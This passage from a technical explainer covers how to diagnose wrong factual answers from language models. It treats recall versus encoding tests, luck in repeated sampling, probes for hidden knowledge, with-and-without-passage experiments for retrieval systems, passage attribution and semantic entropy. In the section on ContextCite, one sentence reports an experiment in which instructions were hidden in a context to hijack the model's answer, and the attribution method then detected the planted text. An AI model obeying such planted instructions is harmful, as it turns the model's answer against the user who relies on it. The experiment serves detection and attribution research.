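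Results on questions about the same fact are not actually independent, so the effect must be smaller than this. The strict rule also does not fully explain the failures to recall encoded facts. Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. Even if only the direct questions counted, it would still fail to recall about 17% of the encoded facts.

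Under the strict rule, a fact can also count as a recall failure even if the model would have answered a particular user's question about it correctly. For example, a model that can name the band's bassist but can't name the bassist's band does not count as knowing the fact. The profile describes the fact in general, so an investigator explaining one wrong answer should look at the grade for that question.

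The multiple-choice results suggest that models struggle with reverse questions because of recall. Most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce an answer, but nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions when they could choose from four options. The models seem able to link band and bassist in both directions, at least when they only have to recognize the answer.

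Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between pairs of wordings and found no significant difference, while Kim and colleagues found that some rewording corrected most errors. Both findings can be true because the statistical comparisons were of average scores. A rewording that corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others leaves the average unchanged but could still produce 50 semantic illusions.

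### What the Wikipedia results leave out

The 95–98% figure applies to facts that the researchers chose because models had probably encoded them. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training data, and the benchmark excludes facts that change over time or have several acceptable answers. Models probably encode a much smaller share of the facts in local news, specialist literature or a company's internal documents.

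Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91% of the WikiProfile facts but directly recalled 45%. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that, without reasoning, it answered only 20.6% of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder test made up of a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. That score doesn't measure how many of the correct answers it failed to give were stored in its weights.

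The encoding test also needs the original text. For the opening date of Bob Marley's museum, an investigator could use the relevant Wikipedia article, as long as the text before the date doesn't mention a year that reveals the answer. Many other facts have no known source text for the model to complete. A hundred words of context may also help a model make an educated guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that were easy to guess.

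*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller cue that doesn't require a source text. The experimenters give the model only the first token of the right answer, and it has to produce the rest. Because the first token is itself a hint, they also try the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand.

Later work on other facts also finds that complete failures of recall can be rare. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. Frontier models failed to produce any verified answer in only 2.19–2.65% of cases, but they often gave one account and left out the others. This measure is easier to pass than WikiProfile because any one of several answers counts as a success.

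Further training can make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on questions from one specialist field reduced its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. This is consistent with the model keeping the facts but becoming worse at recalling them. However, the multiple-choice tests covered different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

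### Luck and the bar for success

The tests differ in how often a model must be right. Suppose that a model answers the museum question wrongly in its original wording and then gets it right in 4 of 30 rewordings (an invented case, but a typical one, since the median semantic illusion in the experiments of Kim and colleagues was right in 13% of rewordings for Llama and 17% for Gemma). The methods would classify it as follows:

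| Method | Rule | Result for 4 right out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **WACK** | Six right out of six to know; none right to lack the knowledge | Almost certainly not "known"; HK- or set aside, depending on the six answers |
| **Kim and colleagues** | One right answer is enough | Semantic illusion, so the fact is accessible |
| **Calderon and colleagues** | More than half right | Not known; only the encoding test can tell whether it is stored |

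The label can also depend on which rewordings an investigator uses. An investigator who draws ten of the 30 at random has an 18% chance of missing all four successes, and would then label the same error a confabulation or expressed uncertainty.

Counting one success as knowledge has a more serious problem, because the model might have guessed. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, the probability of at least one success in 30 independent tries is

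$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

With ten tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is still about 40%, so a model that knows nothing about the museum could easily be given the label "semantic illusion". The true figure is lower because answers to similar prompts are not independent. If the model gave the same guess every time, the chance would stay at 5%.

Four correct answers are better evidence of knowledge than one. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would succeed four or more times in 30 tries only about 6% of the time. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many plausible answers there are. If the question asked for the month the museum opened, and the model picked a month at random each time, it would be right four or more times in about 24% of cases. Blind guessing has almost no chance of producing the name of an obscure band's bassist, so even one correct answer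 would be strong evidence of knowledge.

Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings didn't give hints, by measuring how much each changed the probability of the right answer:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

Here $A$ is the right answer, $Q$ the original question and $V$ the rewording. The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the rewordings didn't hint at the answer, but the model could still have guessed correctly without a hint. The higher repair rate for semantic illusions doesn't rule out lucky guesses either, because an answer with a 13% chance of appearing is easier to elicit than one with almost none, whether it comes from a stored fact or a guess.

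The majority rule in WikiProfile protects much better against this kind of luck. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would succeed at least five times out of eight in fewer than 2 cases in 100,000. But the rule can't exclude a good guess that the model makes consistently, such as the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. It also discards weak signs of knowledge, such as a rare name that the model produces once in eight tries. No single threshold suits every question, so an investigator should compare the model's success rate with the rate that guessing could achieve on that question.

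### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning helps with questions like the name of a bassist, even though they need no chain of logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Thinking to Recall* on three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

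Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions generated from templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Beyond a certain length, adding more filler stopped helping and eventually reduced the gain.

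The rest seems to come from related facts that the model recalls on the way. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The experimenters then switched reasoning off and put the recalled facts in the prompt, without the statement that gave the answer. The model was right again, but it failed when they replaced the facts with filler of a similar length. (A retrieved passage might remind a model of a fact in much the same way.)

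Lucky guesses are a problem here too. A guess with a 1% chance of being right will succeed at least once in 100 independent answers 63% of the time, so reasoning might only be producing a wider range of guesses. Calderon and colleagues have evidence against this for reasoning models, which became more consistently right when they reasoned. More varied guessing would not make them more consistent. Reasoning also recovered far fewer of the facts that the models hadn't encoded (less than 20%).

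The evidence is weaker for models without special training in reasoning. When prompted to think step by step, the larger Gemma 3 models were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently, so a correct answer they give after reasoning could well be luck.

A wrong answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact either. The model can recall false facts while reasoning and in effect create its own misleading context. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the reasoning by web search. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the recalled facts were true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers. A smaller gap remained when the team compared different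 attempts at the same question.

Models may also reason poorly when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did not do their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that further training with rewards for correct answers could improve their recall. A "recall failure" in WikiProfile therefore means the model's usual reasoning didn't find the fact, though better reasoning might.

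### Knowledge visible only in hidden states

Some facts may leave a trace inside the model even though it never produces them. The 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* for which a probe recognised an answer that the model had failed to give in 1,000 attempts are the clearest candidates. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge there as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers. The degree of knowledge is the fraction of pairs in the correct order:

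$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\big)$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An *external* score uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score can use hidden states, and here a probe computes it. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

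The scores differ on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Ranking by probability put 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order, and asking the model to judge each answer put 5 in the right order. The probe ordered all 8 correctly, even though the model never generated the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

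Across all questions, the probe's average score was 40% higher than the best external method's, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Differences this consistent are not due to luck, but the result for a single question can be. With two right answers and four wrong ones, as in the Volvo case, a random ranking puts both right answers on top one time in 15. A finding of "perfect knowledge" of one fact is therefore more convincing when the probe ranked the right answers above many wrong ones.

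A probe also has an easier task than the model, because the experimenters supply the right answer and the probe only has to recognise it. When they used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it reached 32.0% when they added the right answer wherever it was missing. Many of the right answers the probe could recognise were of no practical use, because the model never generated them.

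Such a case is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues would probably label the error a confabulation, since a model that fails 1,000 times with one wording may well fail with ten others. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model might recall some hidden knowledge in the right context, which would make the error a recall failure. *Inside-Out* doesn't settle this, because it used one wording per question and no source text. It also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, since generating and grading 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute.

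## Testing whether the passages caused the error

To explain a retrieval system's wrong answer, an investigator needs to compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the passages in the prompt.

### Three versions of the prompt

In the basic experiment, the investigator asks the question several times without passages, several times with the retrieved passages, and several times with altered passages. The model, question wording, decoding settings and instructions should stay the same, so the instructions have to make sense in all three cases (for example, "use any passages provided").

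The investigator records whether each answer is right, wrong or a refusal, and whether it appears in the passages. Refusals need a separate count because passages can make a model less likely to decline. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. If a model declines without the passages and answers wrongly with them, the passages caused the error, even if the model never knew the right answer.

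Altering a passage shows where an answer came from. Suppose a model answers 1987 after reading a page that gives 1987 as the museum's opening year. The investigator changes every 1987 on the page to 1979 and asks again. If the answer becomes 1979, the model is copying the page. If it stays 1987, the answer probably comes from the model's weights.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The result was unclear in 19–24% of cases. In the rest, the models kept the original value 1.2–15.7% of the time, depending on the model.

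The results depend on which parts of a passage are altered and by how much. At first the team changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the original year still appeared in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates at which models kept the original answer. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the new one was 2 to 5 years away, but 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of the largest model's cases, the answer included the altered value, the value the model had memorized, and an objection that the source looked wrong.

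A model may take its answer from a passage even when it can answer correctly without one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

### FaithfulRAG's rule for sorting errors

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, sort errors by comparing one answer given without the passage and one given with it. The table shows their rule and how often each class occurred when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from two datasets, as a percentage of all questions:

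| The wrong answer given with the passage | Class | MuSiQue | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the same as the answer without it** | Over-confidence: the model ignored the passage | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| **Is different, and appears in the passage** | Incorrect match: the passage misled the model | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| **Anything else** | Case 3 | 13.3 | 7.0 |

Case 3 includes new wrong answers that the passage doesn't contain. Case 3 makes up about 40% of the errors on MuSiQue, so the rule leaves many errors unexplained.

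The passages behind these percentages were altered to contain false facts, and the scoring seems to count the false answer as right. Llama's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 11.2% without the altered passages to 67.8% with them, which would make little sense if only true answers counted. An "over-confidence error" in this experiment may therefore be a true answer drawn from the model's weights. An "incorrect match" means that the model picked the wrong item from the passage rather than the planted false answer.

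The rule can also sort errors made with ordinary passages and scored against the correct answers, but it has two weaknesses. Identical answers with and without the passage don't prove that the model ignored it, because the passage may contain the same mistake as the weights. The rule also doesn't check whether the answer without the passage was right, so it counts a model as misled even if the model only swapped one wrong answer for another.

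The classes are still useful for choosing a fix. Zhang and colleagues tested COIECD, a decoding method that makes a model follow its passages more closely. On MuSiQue, it cut over-confidence errors from 13.6% to 5.7% but raised incorrect matches from 5.2% to 17.7%, and total errors rose slightly.

### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without passages and then with them (all the numbers are invented):

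| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without (60)** | 48 | 12 |
| **Wrong without (40)** | 25 | 15 |

The passages raise the score from 60 to 73, a gain of 13 that hides 12 losses. Of the 15 answers that stay wrong, 6 now repeat something from the passages. Assume that the other 9 are the same wrong answers as before. The 27 errors then divide as follows:

| Errors | Without passages | With passages | With-and-without test | FaithfulRAG's rule |
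|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | Right | Wrong | Context-induced | Incorrect match if the answer is in the passages, otherwise Case 3 |
| **9** | Wrong | Same wrong answer | Knowledge gap | Over-confidence |
| **6** | Wrong | Wrong answer from the passages | Open | Incorrect match |

The test assigns a cause to 21 of the 27 errors. In the 12 context-induced errors, the model answered correctly without the passages but incorrectly with them. In the 9 knowledge-gap errors, it would have made the same mistake without the passages, which failed to correct it. The model may still have stored some of those facts without being able to recall them. The remaining 6 errors could have either cause or both, and they need separate treatment. FaithfulRAG's rule puts these 6 in the same class as some or all of the 12, although only the 12 show that the passages led the model away from a right answer.

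### Answers that flip by chance

If the investigator took only one answer per condition, all 12 of the context-induced errors could be due to chance. Suppose that on 75 of the questions the model is right 80% of the time, whether or not it sees the passages. On the other 25 it is never right without them. The expected number of right answers without passages is $75 \times 0.8 = 60$. The expected number that are right without passages and wrong with them is

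$$75 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 12$$

Chance would also turn 12 wrong answers right. If the passages supplied the answer to 13 of the other 25 questions, every number in the first table would be the same, even though the passages had done no harm.

If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ in both conditions, its answer will change from right to wrong by chance with probability $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 25%, when the model is right half the time.

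Repeated sampling removes many of these false flips. If the investigator takes ten answers per condition and counts a question as right when at least six of them are correct, the expected number of false flips among the 75 questions falls from 12 to about 2. A majority vote hardly helps when $p$ is near 0.5, so it is better to compare the success rates themselves. Even then, ten answers per condition leave some doubt about a single question. A gap at least as large as eight correct answers without the passages and three with them would arise about 7% of the time if the passages made no difference, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

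Greedy decoding avoids random sampling, but any small change to the prompt can still change the answer if two answers are almost equally probable. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and one answer per condition, so this instability can't be estimated from their results. The WACK experiments with harmless instructions showed that it can be substantial.

Two controls help. Running the no-passage condition twice shows how many answers flip by chance, and adding a harmless sentence instead of a passage shows how many flip after any change to the prompt. Only flips beyond those numbers count as evidence against the passages. (The same samples also show how uncertain the model is, which can be informative in itself.)

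### Auditing the passages

When the comparison points to the passages, someone has to read them to find out what went wrong. There are five main possibilities, shown here with invented passages about the Bob Marley museum:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| **False** | The page gives 1987 as the opening year |
| **Outdated** | The page gives last year's ticket price, which has since changed |
| **Irrelevant** | The page describes a different museum that opened in 1987 |
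| **Insufficient** | The page describes the right museum but gives no opening date |
| **Correct but misread** | The page gives 1986 for the opening and 1987 for a later event, and the model picks 1987 |

Joren and colleagues developed a way to check for insufficient passages on a large scale. They call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The information doesn't have to be true, so a page with the wrong opening year is sufficient too. This lets researchers label passages without knowing the right answer, but they need a separate check for false and outdated statements.

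The team labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one solved example, agreed with 93% of them. Checking only whether the context contained the reference answer matched the hand labels 81% of the time. The team then used Gemini to label three larger datasets. It rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only 44.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

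On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, four models from 2024 gave these results, in percent:

| | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| **GPT-4o** | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

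All four models gave some wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, though the sample was small (63 sufficient pairs and 52 insufficient ones). Better retrieval alone would not prevent these errors. Joren and colleagues examined such cases in the larger datasets. In some, the passage conflicted with the reference answer, and in others, the model had failed to combine facts that were all in the context. In a substantial number, the team could not easily determine the source of the error.

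Labeling a context insufficient doesn't identify the cause of an error either. On the larger datasets, the three strongest models still answered 33–61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they could answer without the context or supply a missing step, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess. When a model answers wrongly with an insufficient passage, the passage may have failed to supply information the model lacked, or it may have distracted the model from an answer it could otherwise have given. The run without passages can separate these two cases.

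### Finding the stage that failed

A passage can be insufficient because the search system lost the relevant text on the way to the model. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe 16 types of error and group them by the stage that causes them:

| Stage | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Chunking** (cutting documents into pieces) | 3 | A chunk about typhoons says "the country" instead of "the Philippines", so the search misses it |
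| **Retrieval** (finding chunks that match the question) | 3 | The question concerns two companies, but the top chunks cover only one |
| **Reranking** (reordering the chunks and dropping the weakest) | 2 | The system finds the chunk with a defendant's sentence but ranks it too low to pass on |
| **Generation** (writing the answer) | 8 | The model mixes up the facts about two defendants |

To use the classification, an operator traces the missing fact through the system. The operator checks whether the fact is in the documents, whether one chunk contains all of it, whether the search found that chunk, and whether the reranker kept it. If the model received the fact and still answered wrongly, the fault lies in generation.

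One answer can involve several types of error, because early failures cause later ones. In the typhoon example, a chunking fault caused retrieval to fail, and the model then gave a vague answer about geography and climate. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the documents themselves, so their 16 types do not cover false or outdated pages.

A stage can fail without causing the error, as the with-and-without test defines cause. Suppose the search misses the only page with the museum's opening date, and the model answers 1987, as it would have without any passages. The operator should repair retrieval, but the error is still a knowledge-gap error.

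### Scoring single passages by removing them

A system may retrieve dozens of passages, and the basic experiment tests them all at once. To find the one responsible, an investigator can remove each in turn and measure how much less probable the model's answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this *leave-one-out* score as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

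where $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question, $C$ the whole context and $s_i$ the passage removed. Suppose the answer "1987" has a probability of 0.6 with all the pages, 0.1 without the Wikipedia page and 0.6 without the travel blog. The Wikipedia page then scores $\log(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.8$ and the blog scores 0.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) explains that each removal takes a single forward pass, in which the model computes the probability of the existing answer instead of writing a new one. Testing 100 passages still takes 101 forward passes, one for the full context and one for each removal, and each processes a long prompt. Liu and colleagues made the calculation up to 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy, by reusing earlier computations, removing whole groups of passages first, and using a smaller model from the same family to estimate the scores.

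*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes random sets of sentences and records how the probability of the answer changes. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. Because a few sentences usually account for most of an answer, the fitting method sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

Another option is to use Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over all possible combinations of the other passages. The number of combinations doubles with each added passage, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds exact calculation practical only for about six documents.

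A high score means that the passage made this answer more probable, not that the passage supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model misreads a correct sentence, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while a removal score can still identify the sentence. When the team hid instructions in a context to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

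Low scores are much harder to interpret. If two pages give the same false date, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still read the other. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this problem in long visual documents. For 41–56% of the test items, removing a single region made that region look unnecessary, although removing every copy of the fact changed the answer. An investigator should therefore remove all passages that make the same claim at once.

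Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, test for such duplication by comparing accuracy under four conditions: no context, the full context, only the top-scoring passages, and everything except those passages. From these they calculate

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

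where $A$ is the accuracy in each condition. In one test with Qwen3-32B, the three top-scoring passages had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. On their own they gave the full benefit of the context, but removing them lost less than half of it, since the other passages could supply much of the same information.

A low score can also mean that the model already knows the fact. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the documents that they later used as context. Three of the four scoring methods then tended to give lower scores, because the models could now produce the answers without the context. The team also used the scores to predict whether each passage contained knowledge from this training or new information. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

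Abbas and colleagues found similar limits when they compared removal scores with their altered-passage test. Leave-one-out scores identified the answers that came from the weights with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, reached 0.51. The altered-passage test gives more direct evidence of where an answer came from because it forces the model to choose between two values, whereas removing a passage takes away support for an answer.

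A high score may mean that removing the Wikipedia page makes "1987" much less probable, but it doesn't show whether the model would then answer 1986, give another wrong year or decline. To find out, the investigator has to remove the page and let the model answer again.

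## What the entropy of sampled answers reveals and misses

An investigator who asks a model the same question several times can also measure how much the answers vary. The usual measure is *entropy*, which is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread over more possibilities. High entropy is often a sign that the model lacks the fact. But a false passage in the context can make a model give the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy is 0.

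### Counting meanings instead of wordings

*Predictive entropy* measures the spread over exact wordings. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, then

$$\mathrm{PE}(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and four have $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

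The drawback is that different wordings can mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The predictive entropy is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Their alternative, *semantic entropy*, first adds up the probabilities of all the answers $s$ that share a meaning $c$:

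$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The meaning "Paris" now has a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning using a small language model that judges whether one statement entails another. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing cluster. If none matches, the answer starts a new cluster. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

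Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that a reader would treat as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm made two clusters and the entropy was misleadingly high. The museum question would have the same problem if some answers gave 1986 and others 11 May 1986.

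Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

They also introduced *discrete semantic entropy*, which needs no token probabilities. It treats each cluster's share of the sampled answers as its probability. If $n_c$ of $N$ answers fall in cluster $c$, the entropy is

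$$-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ln \frac{n_c}{N}$$

This version performed about as well, and an outsider can use it on any model that answers questions.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each GPT-4 biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies over each claim's questions.

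In the question-answering tests, the team withheld the passages supplied with some question sets because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The AUROC of 0.790 therefore comes from closed-book answers, where a misleading passage cannot have caused the errors.

### Ten answers to the museum question

Suppose a model answers the question about Bob Marley's museum ten times without passages (the answers are invented). Four answers give 1987, three give 1986, two give 1985 and one gives 1990. The discrete semantic entropy is

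$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.28 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose the prompt includes a page that gives 1987, and the model copies that year all ten times. There is only one cluster, with a probability of 1, so the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. Other situations can also give 0:

| Situation | Ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the date** | 1986 ten times | 0 |
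| **The model has no reliable memory of the date** | 1987 four times, 1986 three times, 1985 twice, 1990 once | 1.28 |
| **The weights hold a false date** | 1987 ten times | 0 |
| **The model copies a false date from a page** | 1987 ten times | 0 |
| **The page contains both years** | 1986 five times, 1987 five times | 0.69 |

Entropy measures how well the sampled answers agree, not whether they are true. Each sample comes from the distribution $p(y \mid x, r)$, which depends on both the question $x$ and the passages $r$. When a question asks for a date that the model's weights contain little information about, and there is no passage, several years can have similar probabilities, so the samples differ. A passage that plainly states one year can raise that year's probability close to 1, whether the passage is right or wrong.

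High entropy without passages therefore suggests a knowledge gap, although a model that stores the fact but recalls it unreliably would also give varied answers. Zero entropy with passages doesn't show that the model knows the answer. If the answer is wrong, it doesn't show that the passages misled the model either, since Simhi and colleagues found confident errors without any passages. The last row of the table shows that passages can also raise entropy.

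Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for persistent errors, which may well have low entropy.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the entropy. In the Paris example, the model answers "London" one time in ten, so all ten samples will mean Paris in about 35% of runs ($0.9^{10}$). The estimate is then 0, although the true entropy is 0.33 nats. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) treats the cluster counts as evidence about the probabilities, not as the probabilities themselves. If there are two possible meanings and every split between them is equally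 plausible beforehand, its basic formula gives an estimate of 0.25 nats for ten identical answers. The full method, which also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, matched the original method's error detection with 59% as many samples.

### Varied answers that are all correct

A model can also give varied answers because the question has several right ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues raised this objection in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), before semantic entropy existed. They first hypothesized that a model gives consistent answers when it knows something and varied ones when it does not, and tested this by sampling 200 answers to each question and estimating the entropy over wordings.

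The hypothesis held up fairly well on TriviaQA, where the questions that their largest model got right had lower entropy on average. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew. The larger models solved harder tasks, but often with several different correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models.

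Semantic entropy answers only part of this objection. It groups "Paris" with "It's Paris", but it counts the names of two actors who have both played Hamlet as different answers, even though both are correct. Ordinary questions that don't look open-ended often have the same problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of which rock is most common in the Earth's crust. Granite is right for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor. The question comes from AmbigQA, a dataset based on Google queries, whose creators found more than half of the queries ambiguous.

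Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that errors became more common as semantic entropy rose when questions were fairly unambiguous, but on highly ambiguous questions the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. They trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust the error predictions. They measured the results with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the score ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every wrong answer ahead of every right one. For Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because the team chose its settings on the same questions it used for the final scores.

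One of their examples is the number of levels in the video game Pac-Man. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error, while the adjusted one gave almost zero. The ambiguity classifier was much less decisive, giving the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance.

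High entropy is therefore stronger evidence that an error comes from missing knowledge when the question clearly has one answer. "What year did the museum open?" is such a question, as long as everyone agrees on what counts as opening.

### Confident errors after falsified passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, directly tested how misleading passages affect a model's uncertainty. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Both sets come with correct supporting passages, which GPT-4.1 mini rewrote to include plausible falsehoods.

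Three open models (Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B) answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the falsified one. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the 15 answers were correct (at least ten) and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were (at most five).

With the correct passages, the share of right answers was close to 1 for most questions. With the falsified passages, it was close to 0 for many questions, and without passages it varied widely. Zhou and colleagues then examined two groups of questions. In the first, the model was mostly wrong without a passage and mostly right with the correct one, so the passage filled a knowledge gap. In the second, the model was mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the falsified one, so the falsified passage caused these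 errors.

Chance is a poor explanation for the second group. If a model answered a question correctly half the time both with and without the passage, it would get at least ten answers right without the passage and at most five right with it in only about 2% of cases.

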